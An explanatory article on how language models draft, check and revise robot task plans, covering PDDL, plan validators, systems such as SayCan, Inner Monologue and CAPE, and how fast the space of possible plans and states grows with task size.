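# Iterative self-correcting robot planning with large language models and the growth of the search space

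## What is a robot task plan, and what makes it correct?

In iterative self-correcting robot planning, a large language model, which is a program trained to continue text, writes a plan for a robot to carry out a task of several steps. Something checks the plan, and the model revises it until it passes. Nearly all the work on the method dates from 2022 or later, but it rests on automated planning, a much older branch of artificial intelligence that defines exactly what a plan is and what counts as a mistake in one. The main worry about the method also comes from automated planning, where the number of possible plans grows very quickly as a task gains objects and steps.

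A task plan is a sequence of named actions meant to achieve a goal. "Move to room 2, pick up ball A" is a short plan.

### Task planning and motion planning

A task plan leaves out almost everything about how the robot's body moves. "Pick up ball A" is a single entry, but to carry it out the robot has to move an arm with half a dozen joints to the right spot without hitting the table, then close its gripper at an angle that holds. Working out these movements is called motion planning. *Integrated Task and Motion Planning*, a survey of the field by Garrett, Chitnis and colleagues (2020), describes it as a search for a path through the robot's configuration space, which has one dimension for every joint the robot can control. A motion planner works with angles and positions, which vary continuously, while a task planner chooses and orders actions from a finite list.

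Geometry can still make a task plan fail. In an example from the survey, the robot must put a pot on one burner of a stove. The obvious plan is to go to the pot, pick it up, carry it to the burner and put it down. If a kettle is already on that burner, no arm movement can place the pot there safely, so the robot needs a different task plan that moves the kettle first.

The division is as old as robot planning. In *STRIPS*, Nilsson and Fikes (1970) described a planning program they were writing for the robot at SRI, a research institute in California. They distinguished the operator, which is the description of an action that the program uses while planning, from the routine that makes the robot act.

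### One robot, four rooms

Suppose a robot works on a floor with four rooms and can go directly from any room to any other. There are three balls, A, B and C. The robot has one gripper and carries one ball at a time. Its three kinds of action are move, pick up and drop.

A state is the set of facts that hold at one moment. For example, at the start the robot is in room 1 with its gripper empty, ball A is in room 2, and balls B and C are in room 3. The state omits the colour of the walls because no action depends on it or changes it.

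Every action has preconditions, the facts that must hold before it can run, and effects, the facts it makes true or false. To drop ball A, the robot must be holding it. Afterwards, the ball is in the robot's current room and the gripper is empty. The goal is a condition on the final state. If the goal is "ball A is in room 4", any final state with ball A in room 4 satisfies it, wherever the robot and the other two balls are.

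Such a description must also account for the facts an action doesn't change. For example, moving the robot from room 1 to room 2 does not move ball B. This is obvious to a person, but an earlier logic-based system that Nilsson and Fikes discuss needed an explicit rule for each fact an action left unchanged. Nilsson and Fikes removed the need for these rules in STRIPS by giving each operator a list of facts to add and a list of facts to delete, and treating every other fact as unchanged.

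The convention survives in the Planning Domain Definition Language, or PDDL, which Drew McDermott and colleagues developed in 1998 so that entrants in the first International Planning Competition could work on the same tasks. A PDDL description comes in two files. The domain file holds the kinds of object, the possible facts about them and the actions. The task file holds the particular objects, the starting state and the goal. In PDDL, the robot's "pick up" action looks like this:

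```
(:action pick-up
  :parameters   (?b - ball ?r - room)
  :precondition (and (robot-at ?r)
                     (ball-at ?b ?r)
                     (gripper-empty))
  :effect       (and (holding ?b)
                     (not (ball-at ?b ?r))
                     (not (gripper-empty))))
```

In plain English, to pick up a ball b in room r, the robot and the ball must both be in r, and the gripper must be empty. Afterwards, the robot is holding b, b is no longer in r, and the gripper is no longer empty. The names with question marks are placeholders for specific balls and rooms. With three balls and four rooms, this one entry covers twelve concrete actions, and adding a fourth ball would not make it longer.

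### Executable plans and correct plans

A plan is executable if every action's preconditions hold when the robot reaches that action. The plan "Pick up ball A, move to room 4, drop ball A" is roughly right but is not executable from the starting state above. The first action fails because the robot is in room 1 and the ball is in room 2.

Each of the three actions in "move to room 2, pick up ball A, move to room 4" can run. The table shows how the state changes through these actions and one more.

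| Action | Robot | Gripper | Ball A |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | room 1 | empty | room 2 |
| move to room 2 | room 2 | empty | room 2 |
| pick up ball A | room 2 | holding A | in the gripper |
| move to room 4 | room 4 | holding A | in the gripper |
| drop ball A | room 4 | empty | room 4 |

After the third action, the robot is in room 4 with the ball in its gripper, but the goal is still unmet. Picking up the ball deleted the fact that it was in room 2, and only a drop action can make it true that the ball is in a room again. The three-step plan is therefore executable but incorrect. Adding "drop ball A" makes it correct, meaning that it is executable and ends in a state that satisfies the goal. One reason to have exact definitions is that a person skimming the three-step plan might accept it because the robot is holding the ball in room 4.

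In symbols, following Aghzal, Plaku and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Large Language Models for Automated Planning*, a task consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a transition function $T$ that takes a state and an action to the next state, a starting state $s_0$, and a set of goal states $G$. A plan $(a_0, a_1, \dots, a_{n-1})$ produces a chain of states

$$s_{i+1} = T(s_i, a_i).$$

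The plan is executable if the preconditions of $a_i$ hold in $s_i$ at every step. It is correct if it is executable and $s_n$ belongs to $G$.

All this assumes that the starting state is completely known and that every action has exactly the effects given in its description. Planning under those assumptions is called classical planning. Real robots can violate the second assumption, for example by dropping an object.

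### Planners and validators

A classical planner takes the PDDL files and searches for a correct plan. Fast Downward, which Helmert describes in *The Fast Downward Planning System* (2011), searches forward from the starting state. In the ball example, the robot can at first only move to room 2, 3 or 4, since room 1 has nothing to pick up. The planner works out the state each move would produce and estimates how far that state is from the goal. The goal is three actions away from room 2 (pick up, move, drop) and four from room 3, so with a good estimate the planner looks next at what the robot could do in room 2. It repeats this process until it reaches a state that satisfies the goal, then returns the actions that led to it.

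Fast Downward computes the estimate by solving simplified pieces of the task, ignoring some of the preconditions. Helmert illustrates the method with a postal service that uses cars to carry parcels within cities and trucks to carry them between cities. All information about parcels or balls comes from the PDDL files, not the program, so the same planner can handle either task.

A validator takes the PDDL files and a finished plan, steps through the plan one action at a time, and reports whether it is correct. The standard validator is VAL (Howey, Long and Fox, 2004). It began as a tool for the third International Planning Competition, whose organisers had several thousand plans to check. When a plan fails, VAL can also output advice on how to repair it. Howey and colleagues wanted that feature for human planners on a space operations project, where a person would draft a plan, VAL would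 report the flaws, and the person would try again. Replacing the person with a language model gives a process close to the loops that researchers built two decades later.

Checking a plan is much easier than finding one, because a validator follows a single sequence of actions while a planner has to choose among many. But VAL can only compare a plan with the written description. If the door of room 4 is locked but the domain file doesn't include locks, VAL will accept the four-step plan even though the robot can't get through the door.

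A planner is sound if every plan it returns is correct, and complete if it finds a plan whenever one exists. A program can have either property without the other. For example, a program that never returns a plan is sound but useless. A program that prints every possible action sequence, shortest first, is complete because it will eventually print a correct plan if one exists, but it is not sound because it also prints many incorrect ones. A plan checker is called sound if it never accepts an incorrect plan.

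A complete planner is guaranteed to find a plan if one exists, but not within any particular time. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) gave three strong classical planners 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory for each of 360 tasks. The best, Scorpion Maidu, solved 234.

One of the eight families of tasks in that test was Blocksworld, a standard test domain for planners and now for language models too. Blocks sit on a table, some of them in stacks, and the goal is to rearrange them into a new set of stacks. The planner may move only one block at a time, and only if nothing lies on top of it. Researchers can make the task as large as they like by adding blocks, so a score on Blocksworld means little without the number of blocks. PlanBench, a common test set for language models, goes up to 5 blocks, with shortest plans of at most 16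 steps. Corrêa and colleagues went up to 477 blocks and plans of more than 1,000 steps.

A well-known shortcut in Blocksworld is to put every block on the table and then build the goal stacks from the bottom up. The resulting plan is correct but often longer than necessary, which is fine in satisficing planning, where any correct plan counts. Optimal planning requires a shortest plan and is considerably harder.

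### Why roboticists turned to language models

A classical planner needs someone to write a description of its world, and for a home or an office that description gets long. It has to include facts such as that milk can't be taken out of the fridge until someone opens the door, and that sponges soak up spills. Singh, Blukis and colleagues (2022) write in *ProgPrompt* that task planning can require "myriad domain knowledge". People also don't write their goals in PDDL, but ask for what they want in ordinary words and leave out most of what they mean.

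Language models seemed to offer a way around both difficulties. They accept instructions in ordinary language, and their training text already contains much of the knowledge about things like fridges and spills that someone would otherwise have to write down. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) describes a trial in which a person told a robot that they had just worked out and asked for a drink and a snack to recover. The robot brought water and an apple, although nobody had given it a rule about soda after exercise.

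A language model generates a plan the same way it generates any other text. It assigns a probability to each possible next word given the words so far, picks one, and repeats. This procedure doesn't check whether each action's preconditions hold or whether the final state meets the goal. Newer models write out long reasoning before they answer and can track the state there, but that reasoning is also generated text and can contain the same kinds of errors. Unlike a classical planner, a language model therefore guarantees neither soundness nor completeness.

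In *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners*, Huang, Abbeel and colleagues (2022) asked models for plans for 88 household tasks in VirtualHome, a simulated home with a fixed set of actions. Human judges read the steps and decided whether they would do the job, which is a looser test of correctness than the one used in planning. They rated 77.86% of the plans from GPT-3, the largest model in the study, as correct. Plans written by people scored 70.05%, though those people had to work within a stricter format. But only 7.79% of GPT-3's plans were executable. Some used words outside the simulator's vocabulary ("microwave the chocolate milk"), and a plan could also fail by taking milk from a fridge that was still shut.

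Huang and colleagues then had a second language model replace each step with the closest match among 47,522 permitted steps. Executability rose to 73.05%, while the judges' approval fell to 66.13%. They also point to the opposite failure, in which a plan can be executed but accomplishes nothing, such as having the agent wander around the house.

SayCan, built by Ahn and colleagues at Google the same year, avoided the vocabulary problem by limiting the model to a fixed list of skills the robot had already learned. For each skill, the model gave the probability that its description was the right next step, and a separately trained function estimated the chance that the skill would succeed from where the robot stood. SayCan multiplied the two numbers, ran the skill with the highest product, added its description to the prompt, and repeated until the top choice was "done". When a user reported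 a spill, SayCan had the robot find a sponge, pick it up and bring it over, whereas an unaided model might have suggested a vacuum cleaner that the robot could not use.

On 101 instructions in a mock kitchen, human raters approved 84% of SayCan's plans, and the robot completed 74% of the tasks. In a real kitchen, the figures were 81% and 60%. Without the estimate of success, raters approved 67% of the plans in the mock kitchen. A few months later, in ProgPrompt, Singh and colleagues had the model write the whole plan as a program instead of scoring every skill in turn. They gave it a program-like list of the available actions and objects, along with example programs.

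Models have become much better since then. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of the 360 tasks, compared with 234 for Scorpion Maidu, but it came with no more of a guarantee than GPT-3 did. Corrêa and colleagues checked every plan with VAL and discarded those that failed, so the combination of model and validator is sound. It is still not complete, because it produced no valid plan for the other 115 tasks.

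## How does a language model draft, check and revise a plan?

Corrêa and colleagues threw away every plan that VAL rejected. A self-correcting loop keeps the rejected plan, puts it back into the model's prompt with an account of the fault, and asks for another. Written as a program, the loop is short:

```
draft = empty
feedback = empty
repeat up to N times:
    draft = model(task, draft, feedback)
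    fault = check(draft)
    if there is no fault:
        return draft
    feedback = feedback + draft + the fault in words
return "no plan found"
```

The model's weights, the numbers that training fixed, stay the same from round to round. Only the prompt changes, so anything the loop gains from a failed draft has to fit into text. Li, Sun and Mu (2025), in *Closed-loop Long-horizon Robotic Planning via Equilibrium Sequence Modeling*, write the whole process as one equation,

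$$x_{t+1} = f(x_t, c_t),$$

where $x_t$ is the current draft, $c_t$ is the feedback so far and $f$ is the model. Both $x_0$ and $c_0$ are empty, so $x_1$ is the first real draft. The check has no symbol of its own because its output is part of $c_t$. When a validator does the checking, $c_t$ contains facts about the plan. When the model checks its own work, $c_t$ is more generated text and can be wrong.

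### Three drafts of one plan

Take the robot with four rooms and three balls again, and suppose balls A and B must both end up in room 4. This is the prompt just before the model writes its third draft, with labels showing when each part went in:

```
(in the prompt from round 1)
Actions: move to a room, pick up a ball, drop a ball.
The robot can hold one ball.
Start: robot in room 1, gripper empty. Ball A in room 2.
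       Balls B and C in room 3.
Goal:  balls A and B in room 4.
```

(added for round 2)
Draft 1: pick up A, move to 4, drop A, move to 3,
         pick up B, move to 4, drop B
Fault:   action 1, pick up A. The robot is in room 1
         and ball A is in room 2.

(added for round 3)
Draft 2: move to 2, pick up A, move to 3, pick up B,
         move to 4, drop A, drop B
Fault:   action 4, pick up B. The gripper is not empty.
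         It is holding ball A.
```

In round 1 the model has only the top part. Its draft takes each ball to room 4 in turn, but its first action is to pick up ball A in a room the robot hasn't entered. The validator finds that the robot and ball A are in different rooms and stops, because an action that can't run produces no next state in which to test the following action. A few lines of ordinary code then turn the failed precondition into a sentence.

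The second draft adds the missing move. It also rearranges the rest so that the robot fetches both balls in one trip, which makes sense for a robot with two grippers. This time the validator stops at action 4. The third draft is correct: "move to 2, pick up A, move to 4, drop A, move to 3, pick up B, move to 4, drop B".

The model introduced the fault in draft 2 while fixing a different one in draft 1. This can happen whenever a model rewrites parts of a plan that were already right. Adding "move to 2" to the front of draft 1 would have produced the correct plan a round earlier.

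The description of the fault also has to be true. *Self-Corrective Task Planning by Inverse Prompting with Large Language Models* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of almost the same mistake. The robot is in room 1, the ball is in room 2, and a model has to judge whether the robot can pick up the ball in room 2. With an ordinary prompt, the model rightly rejected the action but gave the false reason that the ball was not in room 2. A planner using that feedback might send the robot to look for the ball elsewhere.

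### Planning while the robot acts

The loop above finishes before the robot moves. An earlier approach was to let the robot start work and revise the plan as it went along. SayCan already chose one skill at a time, but it added each chosen skill to the prompt as if the robot had carried it out successfully. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2022), in *Inner Monologue*, changed this by adding a line of text after each action to describe what had actually happened. (The first author also led *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners*.)

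The text added to the prompt can come from a success detector, a program that judges whether the last action worked, or from an object recogniser that lists what the camera can see. The model can also ask a person a question and receive the answer in its prompt. It then writes the next action. In this version of the loop, the model never drafts a complete plan that could be checked in advance. The robot stops when the model produces no further steps or, in the simulated tests, after 15 steps.

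Huang and colleagues tried this on a real robot arm that had to finish a stack of blocks and sort food from condiments. They added random errors of a few millimetres to the arm's movements so that some actions would fail. A version that recognised the objects only at the start succeeded in 20% of runs. The success rate was 90% when the system checked whether each action had worked and then listed the objects again, though there were only 10 runs per task.

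Inner Monologue reports 120 evaluations in SayCan's kitchen, in some of which a person deliberately made the robot's actions fail. SayCan completed 30.8% of the tasks and Inner Monologue 60.4%. The interference accounts for much of that gap. On tasks involving drawers, SayCan succeeded 83.3% of the time without interference and never with it, whereas Inner Monologue succeeded 44.4% of the time under interference. A person supplied the list of visible objects, so these figures don't include the errors of an automatic recogniser.

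The model could sometimes choose a new goal as well as retry a failed action. In one run, the instruction was to put any two blocks in a purple bowl, but the experimenters had made the purple block too heavy to lift. After the robot failed to lift it and the model received a hint about the weight, the model proposed finding a lighter block, and the robot finished the task.

This kind of feedback can also mislead the planner. If the success detector misses a success, the robot repeats an action it has already completed. If it reports a success that never happened, the planner chooses every later action as though that step had been completed. Huang and colleagues also saw the model ignore correct feedback and propose actions on objects that weren't in the scene.

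### Checking the whole plan first

A robot that discovers a mistake halfway through a job can't always undo it. In draft 2 above, the robot would reach room 3 still holding ball A and could go and put it down. But a robot that had poured milk into the wrong container could not recover it. Checking the complete plan before the robot starts prevents mistakes that a checker can foresee, but not accidents such as a dropped ball.

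*ISR-LLM* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2023) describes a loop of this kind with three stages. A model first translates the instruction into PDDL. A model then writes the entire plan, and a validator checks it and returns any errors for another attempt. The validator can be the model itself, which is called self-validation, or a separate program with rules for each action.

The task is written in PDDL, but no classical planner searches for the plan. The translation into PDDL gives the planning model and the validator the same precise starting state and goal. It can also introduce errors. If it leaves ball B out of the goal, a plan that never touches ball B can pass validation.

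ISR-LLM's three test domains have since become a small standard set. They are Blocksworld; Ballmoving, which is nearly the same as the running example; and Cooking, in which the robot distributes up to six ingredients among several pots according to recipes. Zhou and colleagues reported that ISR-LLM had markedly higher success rates than earlier planners based on language models.

Lee and colleagues later repeated the comparison in these domains with newer models, using three or four balls, blocks or pots. They ran 20 random tasks for each setting and allowed up to 10 refinements. Averaged over all settings, GPT-4o-mini succeeded on 54% of tasks with no check, 61% when it checked its own plans, and 70% with a rule-based validator. For Gemini 1.5 Flash, the figures were 59%, about 70%, and 89%.

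The averages obscure how Gemini 1.5 Flash did on the hard tasks with four balls, where plans had 13 actions on average. It succeeded on 25% of these tasks both without a check and when it checked itself, and on 55% with the external validator. Later methods have improved self-checking, and Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025) found significant gains from it in Blocksworld with no outside verifier.

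Some recent systems draft, check and revise the PDDL description instead of the plan, and leave the search to a classical planner. In the framework that *Training the Orchestrator* (2026) builds on, Fast Downward and VAL run again after each change to the description. *PDDLCoder* (2026) also revises its own PDDL. It obtained executable plans for 89.6% of 106 test problems, compared with at most 74.5% for models that wrote the plans directly.

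### Repairing one step or rewriting the plan

*CAPE* (Raman, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) presents a planning loop designed for actions that fail because the robot must do something else first. For example, a robot that is sitting down can't walk until it stands up, however often it tries. The feedback "the action failed" is less useful here than when the gripper slipped, because a second attempt may work after a slip.

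CAPE requires a list of preconditions for each of the robot's skills. A language model proposes the next step in ordinary words, and a second, smaller model matches it to one of the skills. The system then tests the skill's preconditions. If one fails, CAPE writes the error under the step and adds the words "A correct step would be to:" for the planning model to complete. The new step goes into the plan, and planning continues from there.

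In one CAPE example, the task is to organise a pantry. The model has the robot walk to the pantry, look at it, walk to the cereal, and put the cereal in the pantry. CAPE inserts the error "I am not holding cereal", and the model adds the missing step of grabbing the cereal. The first three steps stay the same.

Raman and colleagues tested this on 100 household tasks in seven VirtualHome scenes, using models from the GPT-3 family. Five people judged whether each plan in a sample achieved its task. They saw each plan only up to the point where it stopped being executable, so a plan that failed early was unlikely to be approved.

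| Method | Judged correct | Executable | Corrections per plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| SayCan, with perfect knowledge of which skills could run | 28.89% | 100% | – |
| Trying other likely steps when one fails | 38.89% | 76.43% | 7.67 |
| CAPE, with the failed precondition in the prompt | 42.59% | 98.29% | 0.72 |
| The same, with a new rule for matching steps to skills | 48.52% | 98.57% | 1.31 |
| The same, with three example corrections as well | 49.63% | 96.29% | 1.82 |

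Only part of the headline rise from 28.89% to 49.63% is due to feedback. SayCan was the weakest method in the comparison, even though every plan it produced could run. At each step it chose from the actions that were possible at that moment, but the chosen actions often didn't complete the task. VirtualHome has more than 50,000 combinations of action and object, too many for SayCan to score at every step, so Raman and colleagues also limited its choice to 1,500 at most.

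A fairer test of the feedback compares CAPE with the method that just tries other likely steps. In this comparison, describing the failed precondition added less than four percentage points of correctness. The new matching rule, which is unrelated to feedback, added about six more. The feedback clearly made far more plans executable, while requiring about a tenth as many corrections.

Raman and colleagues also tested CAPE on Spot, a four-legged robot with one arm, using six tasks in two places. The judges approved 50% of CAPE's plans and 28.33% of SayCan's. One task was to prepare for a run, and the model's first step was to walk to the shoes. This step failed because the robot was sitting down, so the model added "stand up". Later the robot had to put down a cap before it could pick up a drink.

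Local repair keeps the good parts of a plan, but it can work badly when the mistake is in an earlier step. Draft 2 in the ball example fails because the robot reaches room 3 with a full gripper. The obvious local repair is to drop ball A there. The robot can then pick up ball B and carry it to room 4, but the next action is "drop ball A", and ball A is still in room 3. The repair is reasonable for the step that failed, but it makes the plan as a whole worse. A model that rewrites the whole plan can instead return to making two trips.

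There is little evidence on whether local replanning works better than replanning the whole sequence. Li and colleagues cite earlier VirtualHome tests with GPT-3.5 in which the two approaches succeeded about equally often, on 37.46% and 37.93% of tasks respectively.

### Remembering failures and knowing when to stop

The round 3 prompt in the ball example still contains the fault from round 1. Without that record, the model could fix the full gripper but leave out the opening move again, returning to draft 1. A loop that keeps only the latest error can repeat the same faulty drafts until it reaches its limit.

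Li and colleagues keep every earlier plan along with its feedback. In symbols,

$$c_{t+1} = (x_{t+1}, \mathrm{Env}(x_{t+1})) \,\|\, c_t,$$

where $\mathrm{Env}$ is the response of the environment, here a simulator, and $\|$ means joining two pieces of text. Another method, Reflexion, has the model write a short reflection on each failure and stores that for later attempts, as *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) describes. CAPE carries less, with the task, the steps so far and the current error in each corrective prompt. The longer the record, the more text the model has to process in every round, on top of a description of the rooms and their contents.

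The loop succeeds when the checker accepts a plan. If the checker is sound, the loop never returns an incorrect plan, however poor the model is. If the checker accepts no plan, the loop stops after a set number of rounds. Lee and colleagues allowed 10 refinements and made the model's word choices more random with each one, so that it would be less likely to repeat a draft.

Li and colleagues instead remove the randomness altogether after the first refinement, because they want the drafts to stop changing. Their loop can stop when a new draft is identical to the last one. A match alone doesn't show that the plan is correct, because a model that copied its input unchanged would produce one immediately for any plan, even a bad one.

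Something close to this happens in one of their examples, where the task was to pick up a razor and shave. A model that they had only prompted to refine its work settled on a plan without making any corrections. The plan required the robot to find a beard, which was not an object in the simulator.

### Training a model to revise

Li and colleagues' method, equilibrium sequence modelling, trains a model so that the plan it settles on is more likely to be right. An equilibrium is a draft that the model returns unchanged, so that $x^* = f(x^*, c)$. Similarly, repeatedly pressing the cosine key on a calculator set to radians brings any starting number close to 0.739, which is its own cosine.

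The direct way to train such a model would be to compare its final plan with a correct one and trace the error back through every round of revision. This takes a great deal of computation and tends to be unstable. Li and colleagues get round it with calculus. Write $\theta$ for the model's weights, $y$ for a known correct plan and $L(x^*, y)$ for the distance between the two plans. Let $J$ be the matrix that records how the model's output changes when the draft it receives changes slightly. Differentiating both sides of $x^* = f_\theta(x^*, c)$ with respect to $\theta$ and collecting terms gives

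$$(I - J)\,\frac{dx^*}{d\theta} = \frac{\partial f_\theta}{\partial \theta},$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The intermediate drafts no longer appear, and only the one the model settled on matters. Solving for $dx^*/d\theta$ means inverting $I - J$, which is still too hard to do exactly, so Li and colleagues replace the inverse with $I$, a shortcut that others had already used for similar networks. The remaining gradient is the one for

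$$\min_\theta \; L(f_\theta(x^*, c),\, y)$$

with $x^*$ held fixed.

This amounts to ordinary supervised training. The model revises a draft until it stops changing, then trains on that final draft paired with the correct plan. After training, it should be more likely to revise similar bad drafts. The derivation treats plans as continuous quantities, but text is discrete, so the derivation is a reason to try the method rather than proof that it works.

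The trained model plans using two nested loops. The inner loop keeps the feedback fixed and revises the draft until it stops changing. The outer loop then sends the settled draft to the simulator, adds the new feedback to the prompt, and restarts the inner loop from that draft. The outer loop runs at most 10 times. To reduce the number of simulator runs, a second language model trained to predict the simulator's feedback replaces the simulator on alternate rounds.

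The tests used Llama 3 8B, a small model, on VirtualHome tasks whose reference plans averaged 10.8 actions. Li and colleagues compared their method with Self-Refine, which prompts a model to revise its own output, and Tree-Planner, which samples many plans and searches among them. All three methods used versions of Llama 3 trained on VirtualHome plans and could make up to 10 corrections.

| Test tasks | Number | Self-Refine | Tree-Planner, 50 samples | Equilibrium model |
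|---|---|---|---|---|
| New scene and new task | 62 | 43.55% | 43.55% | 56.45% |
| New scene only | 95 | 54.74% | 58.95% | 77.89% |
| New task only | 468 | 39.96% | 43.38% | 54.91% |

The difference in the first row is eight tasks, 35 against 27. The last row is more convincing because it shows a similar advantage over many more tasks. Li and colleagues also found that their model succeeded more than twice as often as the others on plans longer than 20 actions.

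Most of the improvement depends on feedback. On the 468 new tasks, a model with ordinary supervised training and no revision succeeded 26.07% of the time. The equilibrium model, revising without feedback, reached 34.62%, below the 40.38% that Tree-Planner reached with 25 samples. With real feedback from the simulator, the equilibrium model reached 56.62%.

Some of that last gain comes from learning what the goal is. The planner is given only a short instruction, while the simulator tests a list of goal conditions hidden from the planner. In a sample prompt from Li and colleagues, the instruction is to take juice from the fridge, get a glass and pour. The draft plan does this, but the feedback is that the task is incomplete because the cup and the table have the wrong relative position. The instruction didn't mention a table, so even a planner that reasoned perfectly about preconditions and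 effects could need that feedback to succeed.

The method also needs more preparation than prompting does. It requires correct plans to train on (735 in this case) and an environment that can respond to the model's attempts. Training took 36 hours, compared with 12 for the baselines, mostly because the model had to revise each draft until the draft stopped changing before it could learn from it.

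## How fast does the number of possible plans grow?

Each round of a self-correcting loop tests one more plan. Li and colleagues allowed at most 10 rounds with the simulator, while a robot with four balls to deliver has tens of millions of action sequences it could carry out. The usual argument against planning with a language model alone starts from numbers like these and how fast they grow when the task has another ball or a few more steps.

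"The number of plans" can mean different things. With four balls, someone could write down about 2.3 × 10²¹ action sequences, of which the robot could carry out about 67 million, but the robot can be in only 2,048 different states.

### Sequences and states

To count sequences, we need a plan length. Delivering a ball takes at most four actions (move, pick up, move, drop), so four balls take at most 16. Most tasks need fewer, because a ball may already be in the right room, or the robot may already be next to the ball it needs. In the tests by Lee and colleagues, plans for the four-ball tasks averaged 13 actions.

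Consider first every sequence that the vocabulary allows, sensible or not. In PDDL, a move usually names the room the robot leaves and the room it enters, which gives 4 × 3 = 12 moves. A pick-up names a ball and a room, which gives 4 × 4 = 16, and there are 16 drops for the same reason. Any of these 44 actions could stand in each of the 13 places in the plan, so the number of written sequences is

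$$44^{13} \approx 2.3 \times 10^{21}.$$

Nearly all of them are nonsense, such as dropping ball A thirteen times in a row.

A planner that searches forward skips the nonsense, because it tries only actions whose preconditions hold. When the robot is carrying a ball, it can move to any of three other rooms or drop the ball, which makes four options. When its gripper is empty, it can make the same three moves or pick up any ball in the room. Four balls spread over four rooms average one ball per room, so this again makes about four options. The branching factor $b$ is therefore about 4, and the number of executable sequences of length $L$ is about

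$$b^L = 4^{13} = 67{,}108{,}864.$$

At any moment, only about one in 11 of the written actions can run. A random 13-step sequence is therefore executable about once in $11^{13}$, or 35 trillion, tries. Few of GPT-3's VirtualHome plans were executable, but far more were than chance would produce.

The number of states doesn't depend on the plan length at all. The robot can be in any of four rooms. If its gripper is empty, each of the $N$ balls can also be in any of four rooms, which gives $4^N$ arrangements. If it is holding a ball, there are $N$ choices for which one, and the other balls have $4^{N-1}$ arrangements. Together, that makes

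$$4 \times (4^N + N \times 4^{N-1}).$$

For four balls this is 4 × (256 + 4 × 64) = 2,048. For ten balls it is 4 × (1,048,576 + 10 × 262,144), or about 14.7 million.

### Why it helps to remember visited states

The 67 million sequences lead to only 2,048 states because most of them are different routes to the same states. If the robot moves to room 2 and then to room 3, it ends up where it would have been if it had gone straight to room 3. If it picks up ball A and drops it again, it has changed nothing. On average, about 32,768 of the 13-step sequences end in each state.

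A planner can keep a list of the states it has visited and drop any new sequence that leads to one of them, because the earlier route already covers anything the robot could do next. It then explores onward from each state at most once. With four balls, that means trying at most 2,048 × 4 = 8,192 actions, however long the plan has to be.

The table extends the counts to larger tasks, on the assumption that plan length grows in proportion to the number of balls. The branching factor rises only slightly, to 4.4 with ten balls and 4.7 with twenty, because only the number of balls within reach increases.

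| Balls | Plan length | Written sequences | Executable sequences | States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 13 | 2.3 × 10²¹ | 6.7 × 10⁷ | 2,048 |
| 10 | 33 | 6.4 × 10⁶⁴ | 2.1 × 10²¹ | 1.5 × 10⁷ |
| 20 | 65 | 2.0 × 10¹⁴⁵ | 3.1 × 10⁴³ | 2.6 × 10¹³ |

A planner that remembers the states it has reached avoids most of the growth in sequences, but the number of states also grows. At 8 bytes each, the states for twenty balls would fill about 200 terabytes, while Corrêa and colleagues gave each planner 8 GiB of memory. With a good estimate of the distance to the goal, a planner such as Fast Downward can still find a correct plan after examining a tiny fraction of the states.

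### What makes the counts grow

Each extra ball multiplies the number of states by between 4 and 5, because the ball can be in any of four rooms or in the gripper. The number of states grows faster in Blocksworld, since every new block is also a new place to put other blocks.

Three blocks have 13 possible arrangements. They can all be on the table (1 way), stand as a pair and a single block (6 ways), or form one stack (6 ways). In general, to arrange $n$ blocks in $k$ stacks, put the blocks in a line, which can be done in $n!$ ways, and cut the line in $k-1$ of the $n-1$ gaps. The order of the stacks on the table doesn't matter, so divide by $k!$. Adding up over all possible numbers of stacks gives

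$$\sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{n!}{k!}\binom{n-1}{k-1}.$$

This comes to 501 arrangements for five blocks and 58,941,091 for ten. An eleventh block multiplies the total by about 14.

Actions that name more objects also enlarge the search. *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* (Bylander, 1994) describes Blocksworld with a single kind of action that moves a block from one place to another. Moving a block off a second block and onto a third involves naming all three, so $b$ blocks give $b^3 - b^2$ actions. That is 900 actions for ten blocks and more than 108 million for 477, the largest number in the tests by Corrêa and colleagues. If lifting a block and putting it down are separate actions, each names at most two blocks, so 477 blocks give only 455,058 actions, but the plan has twice as many steps.

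Making a task longer without adding new objects increases the number of possible sequences but not the number of states. Ten more steps with four options each multiply the number of executable sequences by about a million.

Adding robots multiplies the options at each step. If each robot has four options, two robots have about 16 joint choices and three have about 64. But two robots may also finish in about half as many steps. Two robots taking 7 steps have about 16⁷ possible plans, which is only four times the 4¹³ for one robot taking 13 steps. With four balls, adding a second robot raises the number of states from 2,048 to 15,360, because each state must also include that robot's room and what it is holding.

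The search space is even larger when the robot lacks information. A robot that doesn't know where the balls are has to plan for a set of possible starting states instead of just one, and 2,048 states can form 2²⁰⁴⁸ different sets, a number with 617 digits. Most of those sets would never come up in practice, and looking into a room can rule out many possibilities at once. But a robot that knows only which room it is in and that its gripper is empty still starts with 256 possible arrangements of four balls.

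An object on a continuous surface can be in infinitely many positions. A planner can make the number finite with a grid, but one-centimetre squares on a table one metre square still give each object 10,000 positions. Four objects then have about 10¹⁶ arrangements, and halving the width of the squares multiplies that by 256. Task planners mostly avoid the problem by using names such as "room 2" or "the burner" instead of coordinates. This fails when the geometry matters, as it did for the pot that had to go on an occupied burner.

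### What complexity theory proves

These counts of candidate plans don't rule out a clever method that goes straight to a correct one. Complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory problems require, deals with that possibility.

Bylander proved that deciding whether a STRIPS task has any plan is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve, however long it takes, with memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size, such as its square or cube. A PSPACE-complete problem is among the hardest in the class, in the sense that a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every other problem in PSPACE.

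The first half of the proof shows that planning needs only modest memory. A task with $n$ facts, each true or false, has at most $2^n$ states. A plan with $2^n$ or more actions must therefore visit some state twice, and removing the actions between the two visits leaves a shorter plan that still works. So if a plan exists, there is one with fewer than $2^n$ actions.

A plan of up to $2^n$ steps could still be far too long to store. Bylander avoids storing it all by checking for a halfway state, which the robot can reach from the start in half the steps and from which it can reach the goal in the other half. The program tries every state as the halfway point and repeats the check on each half, down to single actions. Halving $2^n$ steps down to one takes only about $n$ rounds, so the program never has to store more than about $n$ states at once. The method is impractically slow, but it needs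 little memory.

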